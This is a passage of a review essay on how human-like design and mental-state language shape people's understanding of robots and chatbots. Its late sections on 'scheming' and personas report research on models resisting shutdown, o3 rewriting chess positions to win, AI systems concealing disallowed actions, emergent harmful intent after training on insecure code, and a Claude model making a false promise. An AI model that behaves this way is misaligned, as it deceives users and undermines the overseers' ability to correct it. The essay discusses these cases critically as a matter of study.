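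In both cases, the display helps less when the robot has a cover. In case A, people would understand the robot best with the display and no cover, so adding a cover to a robot with a display makes understanding worse. In case B, they would understand it best with both. A smaller benefit from the display is therefore not enough to show that the cover made understanding worse overall.

The idea that the cover competed for attention is also only an inference. The display might have added less because people who watched the covered robot already knew some of the information displayed. Tracking where people look could help distinguish these explanations. In *Should robots display what they hear?*, Rudaz and Licoppe analysed where people looked during conversations with a robot that displayed the output of its speech recogniser. They were mainly interested in whether showing people what the robot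 had heard affects how misunderstandings arise and how people deal with them.

A display may offset a bee costume more easily than a human form. In their paper on the phone version of ABOD3, Rotsidis and colleagues argue that humanoid appearance "will always be deceptive at the implicit level", though they offer this as an argument rather than a result. They planned to study whether explicitly understanding that Pepper is a machine changes how useful people find it. If they are right about appearance, someone could correctly answer every question about how Pepper works and still react to it as if it were a person.

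### Human-like wording from a human-like robot

Zhong, Fraile and colleagues (2023), in *A case study in designing trustworthy interactions*, come closest to separating what a robot discloses from how human it sounds. They filmed the robot Pepper screening an actress, "Mary", for depression linked to pregnancy. Pepper made a preliminary assessment from Mary's phone app data, asked her to fill in a standard questionnaire and discussed her answers. It concluded that she was at high risk and suggested that she see a doctor, but she declined.

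The researchers wrote four versions of Pepper's script. In the human-like versions, Pepper talked as a member of the medical team and used phrases such as "I'm happy to see you today". In the machine-like versions, it avoided "I", claimed no emotions and referred to "data" and "algorithms". Separately, the researchers varied how much Pepper disclosed. In the more open versions, Pepper specified which data it used, gave Mary's questionnaire score and the usual threshold for referral, and said that her tone of voice had been taken into account. These versions also included a chart showing how much each answer in the app had contributed to the preliminary assessment. The less open versions included a drawing of the stages of pregnancy instead.

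Each of 147 mothers watched one version online. Afterwards they wrote down what they thought Pepper had used for its prediction, and two annotators checked what each answer mentioned:

| | Machine-like, less open | Human-like, less open | Machine-like, more open | Human-like, more open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 41 | 31 | 38 | 37 |
| Mentioned the questionnaire | 63% | 81% | 53% | 76% |
| Mentioned tone of voice | 2% | 3% | 47% | 27% |

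Disclosure clearly helped people learn about tone of voice, but most viewers of the open versions did not mention it, even though Pepper had told them. Neither change to the script significantly affected whether people held false beliefs about what Pepper had used. One of those beliefs was that Pepper had considered what Mary said in the discussion. The less open script made this mistake easy, because it attributed the result partly to "our conversation just now".

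The effect of human-like wording is unclear. Across the open and less open versions combined, 78% of people who heard human-like wording mentioned the questionnaire, compared with 58% of those who heard machine-like wording. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance if this were the only comparison (p ≈ 0.01), but the researchers checked five such points, and their own test across all four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). In the open versions, people who heard human-like wording were less likely to mention tone of voice (p ≈ 0.07). Human-like wording may have made some facts more memorable and others less so, or both differences may be due to chance.

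Zhong and colleagues excluded 23 people because their written answers did not seem to be in good faith. That is sensible for an online survey, but they used the same answers to measure understanding, so the real level may have been even lower than they reported.

Openness increased persuasion more than understanding. In exploratory analyses, people who saw the open versions disagreed more with Mary's decision to decline the appointment, by 0.46 standard deviations, and more of them said it was clear how Pepper had reached its recommendation. Agreeing with Pepper was reasonable, since in the open script Mary scored 13 on a questionnaire where 10 was the usual threshold for referral. But Pepper was right in every version, so the experiment could not show whether the same explanations would have persuaded people to accept bad advice.

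Wording had no significant effect on how human-like Pepper seemed. The researchers suspect that this impression depends mostly on the robot's body. All four versions had the same body and voice, so the study cannot show what either contributed. Testing that would require another group to read the same script on an ordinary tablet.

### A virtual character that presents explanations

Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2021), in *"Let Me Explain!"*, tested whether a virtual character affects trust in a simple program that recognised spoken keywords. People saw visual explanations of how the program had classified the words, with comments presented as text, as a voice, or by a speaking on-screen character. Trust followed a rising trend across these formats and was highest with the character.

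The study mainly measured perceived trust, so it does not show that people understood the program better. The character did not make the program more accurate, so extra trust would have been justified only if people had previously trusted the program too little. The study could have asked people to predict which recordings the program would misclassify, which would have shown whether the character helped them follow the explanation or just made it more convincing.

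### What research on human-like robots usually measures

The wider research also focuses mainly on trust and liking. Zhong and colleagues summarise a 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, which statistically combined the results of many studies. Overall, human-like design made robots seem more likeable and intelligent, and increased trust, acceptance, pleasure and social behaviour towards them. These benefits depended on the type of feature and the context, and human-like design sometimes had unintended effects.

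None of these outcomes measures the accuracy of a person's mental model. People may give a robot the same intelligence rating whether they have noticed something it can really do or are responding to a human-like feature such as eyebrows. Roesler and colleagues also suggest that human-like features can improve task performance when they are relevant to the task. Task performance is closer to a measure of understanding, but earlier research on simulated industrial processes found that people can perform well with a system they understand poorly.

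*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* is another meta-analysis, with 49 studies and 3,556 participants. It examines the hypothesis that people respond more positively to robots as they become more human-like, until they become so human-like that they put people off. Its 131 evaluations of robots all come from the Godspeed questionnaire, on which people with the phone app rated R5 as more "alive". Researchers cannot learn from such ratings, however many they combine, whether people know what a robot can do. They could easily add a few factual questions to these studies, such as whether the robot can lift a cup, recognise a face or remember the conversation tomorrow. Asking these questions before and after people meet the robot would show which mistaken expectations come from its form and which remain afterwards.

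## Human-like names, wording and conversation in chatbots

A chatbot on a screen has no body, so designers who want it to seem human use smaller cues. They can give it a name and a picture, have it write in the first person, make it warm and talkative, add hesitations and delays, or let it claim to have feelings. Products usually combine several of these cues. Many experiments do too, which makes it hard to tell which cue has which effect. As with robots, researchers have mostly measured attitudes, sometimes reliance, and rarely whether people's beliefs are accurate.

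### Conversations in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) report two studies in which 3,500 people chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In the first, 1,100 people from ten countries talked with it for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to have a body or emotions.

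Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 25% as machinelike. On similar five-point scales, 90% rated it as at least somewhat intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious.

The figure for consciousness is hard to interpret because "conscious" can mean having experiences or just being alert and responsive. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked a more specific question in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* and got a very different result. They asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The median rating was 6, and 43% chose 1. Nationality may explain some of the gap. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study, people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.29 out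 of 5 on average, compared with 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil. But the researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate differences between groups.

Participants also described what made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their perspective (24%), how fast it replied (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge human-likeness by how a chatbot converses, and that researchers have focused too much on abstract traits.

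That is plausible, but the question encouraged this kind of answer by asking for something specific about the system. People can more easily point to observable behavior, such as a quick reply, than to something like a soul. Someone who believes the chatbot is conscious because it replies fluently might mention only the fluency. The percentages are also rough, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and two researchers who sorted a sample by hand agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.28).

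### A more human version of the same chatbot

For the second study, the researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They made four versions of the chatbot, each with a human-like or machine-like design and either sociable or not. The human-like design had a name such as Alex, a picture of a person, informal language with emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like design had a picture of a robot and gave quick, neutral replies. The sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

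Compared with the plainest version, the human-like design alone raised the humanlike rating by 0.204 points on the five-point scale, and sociability alone raised it by 0.181. Together they raised it by 0.386 (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522), almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the two sets of cues seem to add up without strengthening each other. Seven of the ten ratings moved in the same direction, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

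The researchers measured trust with questions and a game. Each player started with 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. A player who sent 40 points, for example, kept 60 and hoped to get back at least 40 of the chatbot's 120. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest one. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

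People sent more messages to the most human-like version of the chatbot than to the plainest one (*d* = 0.25, a small effect). Part of this difference may be politeness, since the sociable versions asked more questions, which people tend to answer.

The results also varied by country. The most human-like version got significantly higher ratings for human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but no added warmth had the opposite effect on all three.

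These national differences need to be confirmed in a second study before anyone designs a product around them. Each version had only about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects reliably. The researchers also made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. If human-like design had no effect, about five of these would still be statistically significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory, but they rely heavily on these results to conclude that rules on human-like AI should take culture into account.

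### What this means for claims of harm

Critics of human-like chatbots often argue that the design makes people see a program as a person and then trust it too much. The experiment supports the first claim but found no average increase in trust, even though it was large and measured both what people said and what they did with money. This is good evidence against the claim that human-like cues raise trust everywhere and in any conversation.

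The study is much weaker evidence that the cues are harmless. A chat about food gives people little chance to act on bad advice, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that the results may differ for medical or financial questions or for someone in a crisis. Even the plainest version was a fluent conversational model, so the study compared a fairly human-like chatbot with a slightly more human-like one. All four researchers worked at Google at the time, although they state that the company had no role in designing the study or deciding to publish it.

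The trust game does not measure reliance on a chatbot's answers either. The researchers told players that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so a player who believed this would have sent it nothing. That player could still trust the chatbot's answers to questions about food.

The study also did not test understanding. Ratings of intelligence and consciousness stayed the same, so the added cues did not shift these beliefs much, but the beliefs may have been wrong to begin with. In the first study, 90% of people already rated the chatbot as intelligent, which left little room for a rise. To measure accuracy, the researchers could have asked participants whether the chatbot had looked anything up during the conversation, or whether it would give the same reply if asked again. If people who talked to "Alex" got more of these questions wrong, the name and chatty style would have harmed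 their understanding in a way that trust scores do not measure.

### A photo, a name and a way of writing

Because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed the name, picture, tone and timing together, their results cannot show which of these mattered. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, separated some of them. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had either a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, and was called either "David" or "bot#156". It wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one. The researchers tested all eight combinations, and people rated how human-like the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

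| Cue | Average rating, machine-like version | Average rating, human-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 3.71 | 4.00 | 0.29 (p = 0.005) |
| Picture | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.20 (p = 0.050) |
| Name | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.01 (p = 0.93) |

Writing style had the largest effect on people's ratings, the photo had a borderline effect, and the name had practically none. A chatbot with a human photo and name but a machine-like writing style scored 0.65 points lower than one with a human photo, name and style, and no higher than a fully machine-like one. All the cues together explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, and the rest came from other sources, such as differences between the people.

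The cues had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism lowers people's sense of risk by increasing trust, and warn that users may feel too safe. They base this conclusion on comparisons between people's ratings. People who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more thought its recommended investment was less risky. But a generally favourable attitude to chatbots, which the researchers did not assign at random, could have raised both the human-likeness and the trust ratings.

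Their own figures also point the other way overall. Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 more points of trust in competence, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 fewer points of perceived risk. Among people with equal trust in its competence, however, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 more points of perceived risk. Adding the two paths gives the total:

0.154 + (0.218 × −0.320) = 0.154 − 0.070 = +0.084

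People who found the chatbot more human-like therefore saw the investment as slightly riskier overall. The drop in perceived risk that the researchers emphasise is in their data, but so is a larger rise.

These are all measures of attitudes. Nobody established how risky the recommended investment was, so a lower risk rating could have been less accurate or more accurate. The link between human-likeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance, but the researchers did not test their knowledge.

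### Hesitation and delay

Designers can also make chatbots hesitate as people do when they talk. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared a speech agent that began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" with one that spoke fluently. The study analysed data from 56 people in Ireland, who took turns with the agent to name and pick out objects on a grid. People rated the two agents as similarly competent and dependable before the game. Afterwards, the rating fell for the fluent agent but not for the hesitant one. Hesitation did not significantly affect how human-like the agent seemed.

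Both agents were recordings with the same job, so the difference in competence ratings does not reflect a difference in ability. People may have been more forgiving of a partner that seemed to be searching for words.

The game also tested whether people kept track of what the agent could see, which is closer to a test of their mental model. Sometimes a person could see a small ring and a large ring, but the large one was hidden from the agent, so the agent didn't need the word "small" to identify the target. People said "small" nearly as often in these cases as when the agent could see both rings. Jacka and colleagues had expected hesitation to make people pay more attention to the agent's point of view, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell whether it had any effect.

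The timing of written replies probably matters too. Nearly a quarter of people in the ten-country study mentioned speed, and Cox and colleagues found that a five-second "thinking" panel could change impressions of a chatbot. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied speed together with emojis and a name, and Reani and colleagues made animated "thinking" dots part of the human-like writing style, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of a delay.

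### "I'm not sure, but"

First-person wording can make a chatbot sound like someone with opinions and doubts. It can also warn people that an answer may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such warnings with 404 Americans, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong.

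One group saw AI answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the web.

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
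| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Rating of the AI's human-likeness (1–5) | – | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Said they understood the AI's answers and when they might be wrong (1–5) | – | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.93 |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly than those who saw plain answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the wording matters, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The clearest difference between them was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, while impersonal hedges did not. The word "I" did not make the system seem more human.

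This experiment measured people's attitudes, their reliance on the AI, and the accuracy of their medical answers. It asked how well they thought they understood the system but did not test their knowledge of it. People who saw plain answers agreed, on average, that they understood what the answers were based on and when they might be wrong. Yet when the AI was wrong, they gave the correct answer 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

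The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. But more than half of the people who saw hedges thought the system hedged when it could not answer a question, for example because it had found conflicting information. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the system's own limitations (21% against 7%). Despite this false belief about why the system hedged, people answered more accurately, probably because the hedges made them check more. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, 11 percentage points more than people who never saw a hedge.

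Random hedging could backfire with a better AI. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered the share of correct answers by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these rough estimates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, adding a hedge to an answer would change people's accuracy by:

0.9 × (−3.0) + 0.1 × 8.4 ≈ −1.9 points

Hedges can help people use an accurate system only if they appear mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person wording such as "I am 60% confident that…", but it also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with users. Stating a percentage makes it more important that the confidence level is accurate, since a user would expect about six in ten such answers to be right.

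### Human-like descriptions of products

Before people use a system, they have often read an advertisement or news story about it, which may describe the program as "knowing" or "deciding" things. Critics worry that this language makes the public overestimate what programs can do. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether such language increases trust. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two legal advisers or two shopping assistants, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. The human-like descriptions used language about thinking, acting independently or communicating, or biological terms such as "neurons".

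Across two studies, 954 people compared pairs of products, with one product in each pair described in human-like terms and the other plainly. Each person answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more as a user, and which they thought would give its users better results. On the trust question, they picked the product with the human-like description 51% of the time (2,544 of 4,985 choices), which is not significantly different from half.

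The type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. In the first study, people preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and plain descriptions of drones. When the researchers changed which kind of human-like language went with which product, people still preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants, but the preference for plain descriptions of drones was no longer significant. Age was the only personal characteristic related to people's choices, mainly because people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like descriptions. With so many comparisons, this could easily be a chance result.

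The experiment measured only stated trust, and forcing people to choose between two products limited what it could show. Many wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less damage. A human-like description might have changed their trust without changing which product seemed safer.

The critics' worry is also mainly about beliefs. A human-like description might lead someone to wrongly conclude that a legal program understands their case, even if they still don't trust it. Inie and colleagues found that people made assumptions about accuracy from very little information, even when the description was plain. One participant expected a skin-scanning app to make few errors because it compared photos. The study would have tested the worry more directly if it had asked readers to list what each product could and could not do.

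### Claims of independence and feeling

A description can also state outright that a system has feelings or makes its own choices. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) examined these claims separately in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze blew in and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other versions stated that Corion could not do these things.

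The first two experiments each described only one of the two traits, and people inferred the other. Those who read that Corion was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it was not, although the text did not mention feelings. Those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. The last two experiments stated whether Corion had each trait, and these inferences became much weaker. The effects below are in standard deviations, with those in the last column calculated from the published test statistics:

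| | Text did not mention the other trait | Text stated whether Corion had the other trait |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience | 1.30 | about 0.25 |
| Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy | 1.64 | about 0.43 |

The two columns come from different experiments, so something else may have contributed to the change. But the difference is large, and suggests that people guess less when told explicitly what a system lacks.

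Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy on how much of a mind people saw in Corion and on their moral concern for AI in general. Autonomy more consistently made AI seem threatening, though only slightly. A chatbot that claims to be happy might therefore lead some users to assume it also sets its own goals. However, participants only read about Corion and had no reason to doubt what they were told. They might be more sceptical of a chatbot's own claims about its feelings.

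Pauketat and colleagues measured attitudes and beliefs about an invented system called Corion, so most of the ratings cannot be right or wrong in the usual sense. When the text described Corion as sentient, high sentience ratings just show that people had read it. In the first two experiments, people credited Corion with abilities that the text gave no facts about, and these unsupported inferences are more informative about their mental models.

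### Beliefs about a chatbot's mind and willingness to take its advice

People who attribute feelings or consciousness to a chatbot may not rely on it more. Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. They also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, half related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and half to experience, such as fear and pleasure.

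People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often when they disagreed with it, while those who attributed more experience to it took the advice slightly less often. Consciousness ratings correlated weakly and negatively with taking advice (−0.10), but positively with how much people said they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general (0.25). A trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that people who see a chatbot as more conscious rely on it more, but in this task they took its advice slightly less often.

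The researchers did not manipulate these beliefs, so the beliefs may not have caused the differences in reliance. The task was also purely factual. Someone who thinks a chatbot has emotions might ignore its answers about population figures but listen to its advice about a relationship.

The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier version of the quiz. It was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own, so taking it did not improve their accuracy. Participants who happened to get better advice were no more likely to accept it, and did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent. They may still have understood ChatGPT correctly. A person who rightly believed that it knows population figures well had good reason to accept the advice, and could not have known that it came from someone else.

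## Whether describing agents in mental terms helps people predict them

People often say that an agent "wants", "believes", "understands" or "is thinking". They may mean this literally or as shorthand. A developer can say that a coding agent "thinks the tests passed" without believing that it has a mind. For people who work with an agent, the practical question is whether such descriptions lead to correct predictions.

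### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known defence of mental terms comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- **Physical stance:** work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics.
- **Design stance:** assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
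- **Intentional stance:** treat it as a rational agent. Work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

One of Dennett's examples is a chess computer that will not take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook. Anyone who plays chess can predict this without seeing the program. Dennett also applies the strategy to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough, but people can predict a thermostat just as easily from the design stance. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), where he argued that attributing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct "if done conservatively". He thought this was most straightforward for machines with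 a known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure people know little about.

Dennett goes further and argues that anything whose behavior people can reliably predict in detail with this strategy really does have beliefs. People can use the strategy without accepting that claim or thinking the agent is conscious. Most participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT very low on consciousness, but participants who thought it was more intelligent took its advice more often.

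Describing an agent in mental terms can lead to wrong predictions when its mechanism is cruder than its apparent goal. Someone who assumes that the robot R5 wants to find people can predict that it will keep exploring and will signal when it meets someone. They would probably also expect it to ignore a dog. But its "Detect Human" drive responds to warmth near an obstacle, so a dog might trigger it. The design stance, which predicts behavior from how a system is designed, works better here, but only for someone who knows the design.

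### Agents built from beliefs and desires

Some programmers build agents that match the intentional stance. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores beliefs about its situation, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes software that uses these records to explain such an agent's actions.

In one example, an agent can get coffee in three ways. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague called Ann has better free coffee, but only when she is in her office. A shop sells good, expensive coffee. The agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. The software can answer two questions about the card:

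| Reason | Type | "Why did you get your own card?" | "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want kitchen coffee | Desire | Included | Left out |
| I have my own card | Belief | Included | Included |
| A staff card is available | Belief | Included | Left out |
| Ann is not in her office | Belief | Included | Left out |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Preference | Included | Included |
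| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | Included | Left out |

The shorter answer is a contrastive explanation, which includes only the reasons that help explain why the agent chose one option over the other. The agent could have got kitchen coffee with either card, so wanting kitchen coffee does not explain why it chose its own card.

In both answers, the mental terms refer to conditions and choices in the program, so both are faithful explanations. But the short answer supports fewer predictions. From it, a listener can work out that the agent would have used a colleague's card if it had lost its own, but not that Ann's return might change its plans. Either answer could also mislead someone who expects the agent to be as flexible as a person. A person who wanted coffee might ask a friend to bring some, but this agent has only three options.

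Winikoff tested such explanations with 104 people, who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. For example, the full explanation of why the robot mixed the ingredients by hand included two goals and the lack of a mixer, while the contrastive one included only the missing mixer.

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who saw full ones. Median trust ratings out of 5 were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). But neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people given no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Two of the full explanations may have been confusing because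 they mentioned guiding a rescuer when the drone was delivering supplies.

Contrastive explanations improved self-rated understanding in only one scenario (p = 0.041). With six independent tests, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result even if the explanations made no difference. People also preferred the full explanation in some cases. When the robot flipped a pancake, the contrastive explanation was just that it had a spatula, because the software had compared flipping the pancake with tossing it. People may have wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, and only the full explanation mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff recommends letting users specify the alternative they have in mind.

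The experiment did not test whether mental terms help people predict an agent. Participants made no predictions, and both kinds of explanation were in the first person and drew on the same beliefs and goals. Another group could have read a version without mental terms, such as "No mixer detected; hand mixing selected", and every group could then have predicted what the robot would do if it had a mixer.

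### Names that claim too much

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned that AI researchers were fooling themselves with the names they gave parts of their programs. A part called "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" can seem to do what the word means, whatever the code does, and the programmer who named it may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott's remedy was to replace the suggestive name with a meaningless one. For example, a program that classifies happiness as a "STATE-OF-MIND" no longer seems to contain any psychology once that label is changed to "G1073".

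The same substitution shows which parts of a mental description are based on the program. If the coffee agent's desire for kitchen coffee were called "G7", the agent would still need a staff card and choose kitchen coffee over the shop's. A listener can safely base predictions on those facts, but any expectation that the agent would enjoy the coffee comes only from the word "want".

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies McDermott's warning to later systems. IBM's scientists know that their question-answering program Watson does not read as people do, and DeepMind's know that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does not have goals as people do. Saying that these programs read or have goals can still mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. The names of tests cause a similar problem, because researchers often name a test after the skill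 they hope it measures.

### "Thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* to calling a language model's reasoning text "thinking". When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", the only change before its next step is that the text now includes that word, whereas something in a person's mind has usually just changed when they say it.

Their main evidence comes from models they trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the solution. For some models, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze. These models still solved mazes accurately. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Writing out a search can therefore help a model even if the search has nothing to do with the maze.

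Kambhampati and colleagues also tested whether a model writes more about harder problems, as the word "thinking" can lead people to expect. When they gave a model an open grid with no walls, where the route is trivial, it often wrote an extremely long record and in many cases ran out of space. The prediction could still seem true for mazes like those in the training data.

These were specialised models, and the results may not carry over to a general model that writes in English. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that one small general model did use most of the steps it wrote when solving simple lookup puzzles. Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that reasoning text creates false trust. They cite Palod and colleagues' experiment as evidence that people who see this text accept wrong answers more often than people who see only the answer. But in the experiment's published figures, the two groups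 accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate. People did little better than guessing in Levy and colleagues' deletion test, which gives some support to the narrower claim that readers cannot follow the model's process from its text.

### "Scheming"

Researchers say an AI system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her researchers recorded impressive moments like this but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unintentionally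 prompting Nim's signs, and that one 16-sign "sentence" was a string of requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming likewise rely on anecdotes, lack proper comparisons and use mental terms that their results do not justify. One study counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might also just have played badly. (They accept the claim of hacking for OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of its games.)

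In other studies, researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to let itself be shut down. If it sometimes kept pursuing the goal, they reported that it was resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If models are just as inconsistent about desserts, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the behaviour, and assuming a desire to survive doesn't improve the prediction.

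They don't deny that AI systems could scheme, and they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. Their criticisms apply to research up to mid-2025. Anthropic's interpretability team has since investigated attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions, so the behaviour is not limited to laboratory experiments. It remains uncertain how well describing such a system as "scheming" helps people predict what else it will do.

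### A character played by a model

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly does not make someone a criminal or predict what they will do outside that story. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use a similar comparison to defend mental terms. They theorize that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend attributing beliefs and goals to this character rather than to the underlying model. Because users mostly interact with the same character, its traits could predict behaviour across many conversations.

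The theory also suggests a way to predict what a model will learn from an example, which is to ask what kind of person would behave that way. Researchers found that a model trained to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps because fulfilling such a request suggests obedience rather than the malice of sabotaging someone's code. The explanation is elegant, but Marks and colleagues applied it to results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones.

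Marks and colleagues expect models to have human-like intentions but not necessarily to carry them out in human-like ways. Models have made mistakes such as answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". They compare this to an author who gives a character a false belief because the author does not know any better. Their theory would be hard to refute if any strange behaviour could be excused as a poor portrayal of the character. But they name evidence that would count against it, such as text that carries a coded message instead of portraying the character. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

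A character's claims about itself can be false even when the theory explains them well. One Claude model, in charge of some vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blazer and tie. The theory can explain this promise because a human shopkeeper might make it, but a customer who believed it would have wrongly expected the model to arrive with the order.

### What Anthropic found about emotion concepts

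Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) links some mental terms to measurable activity inside a model. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and identified the activation pattern typical of each emotion. The "afraid" pattern became stronger when a user reported taking a more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

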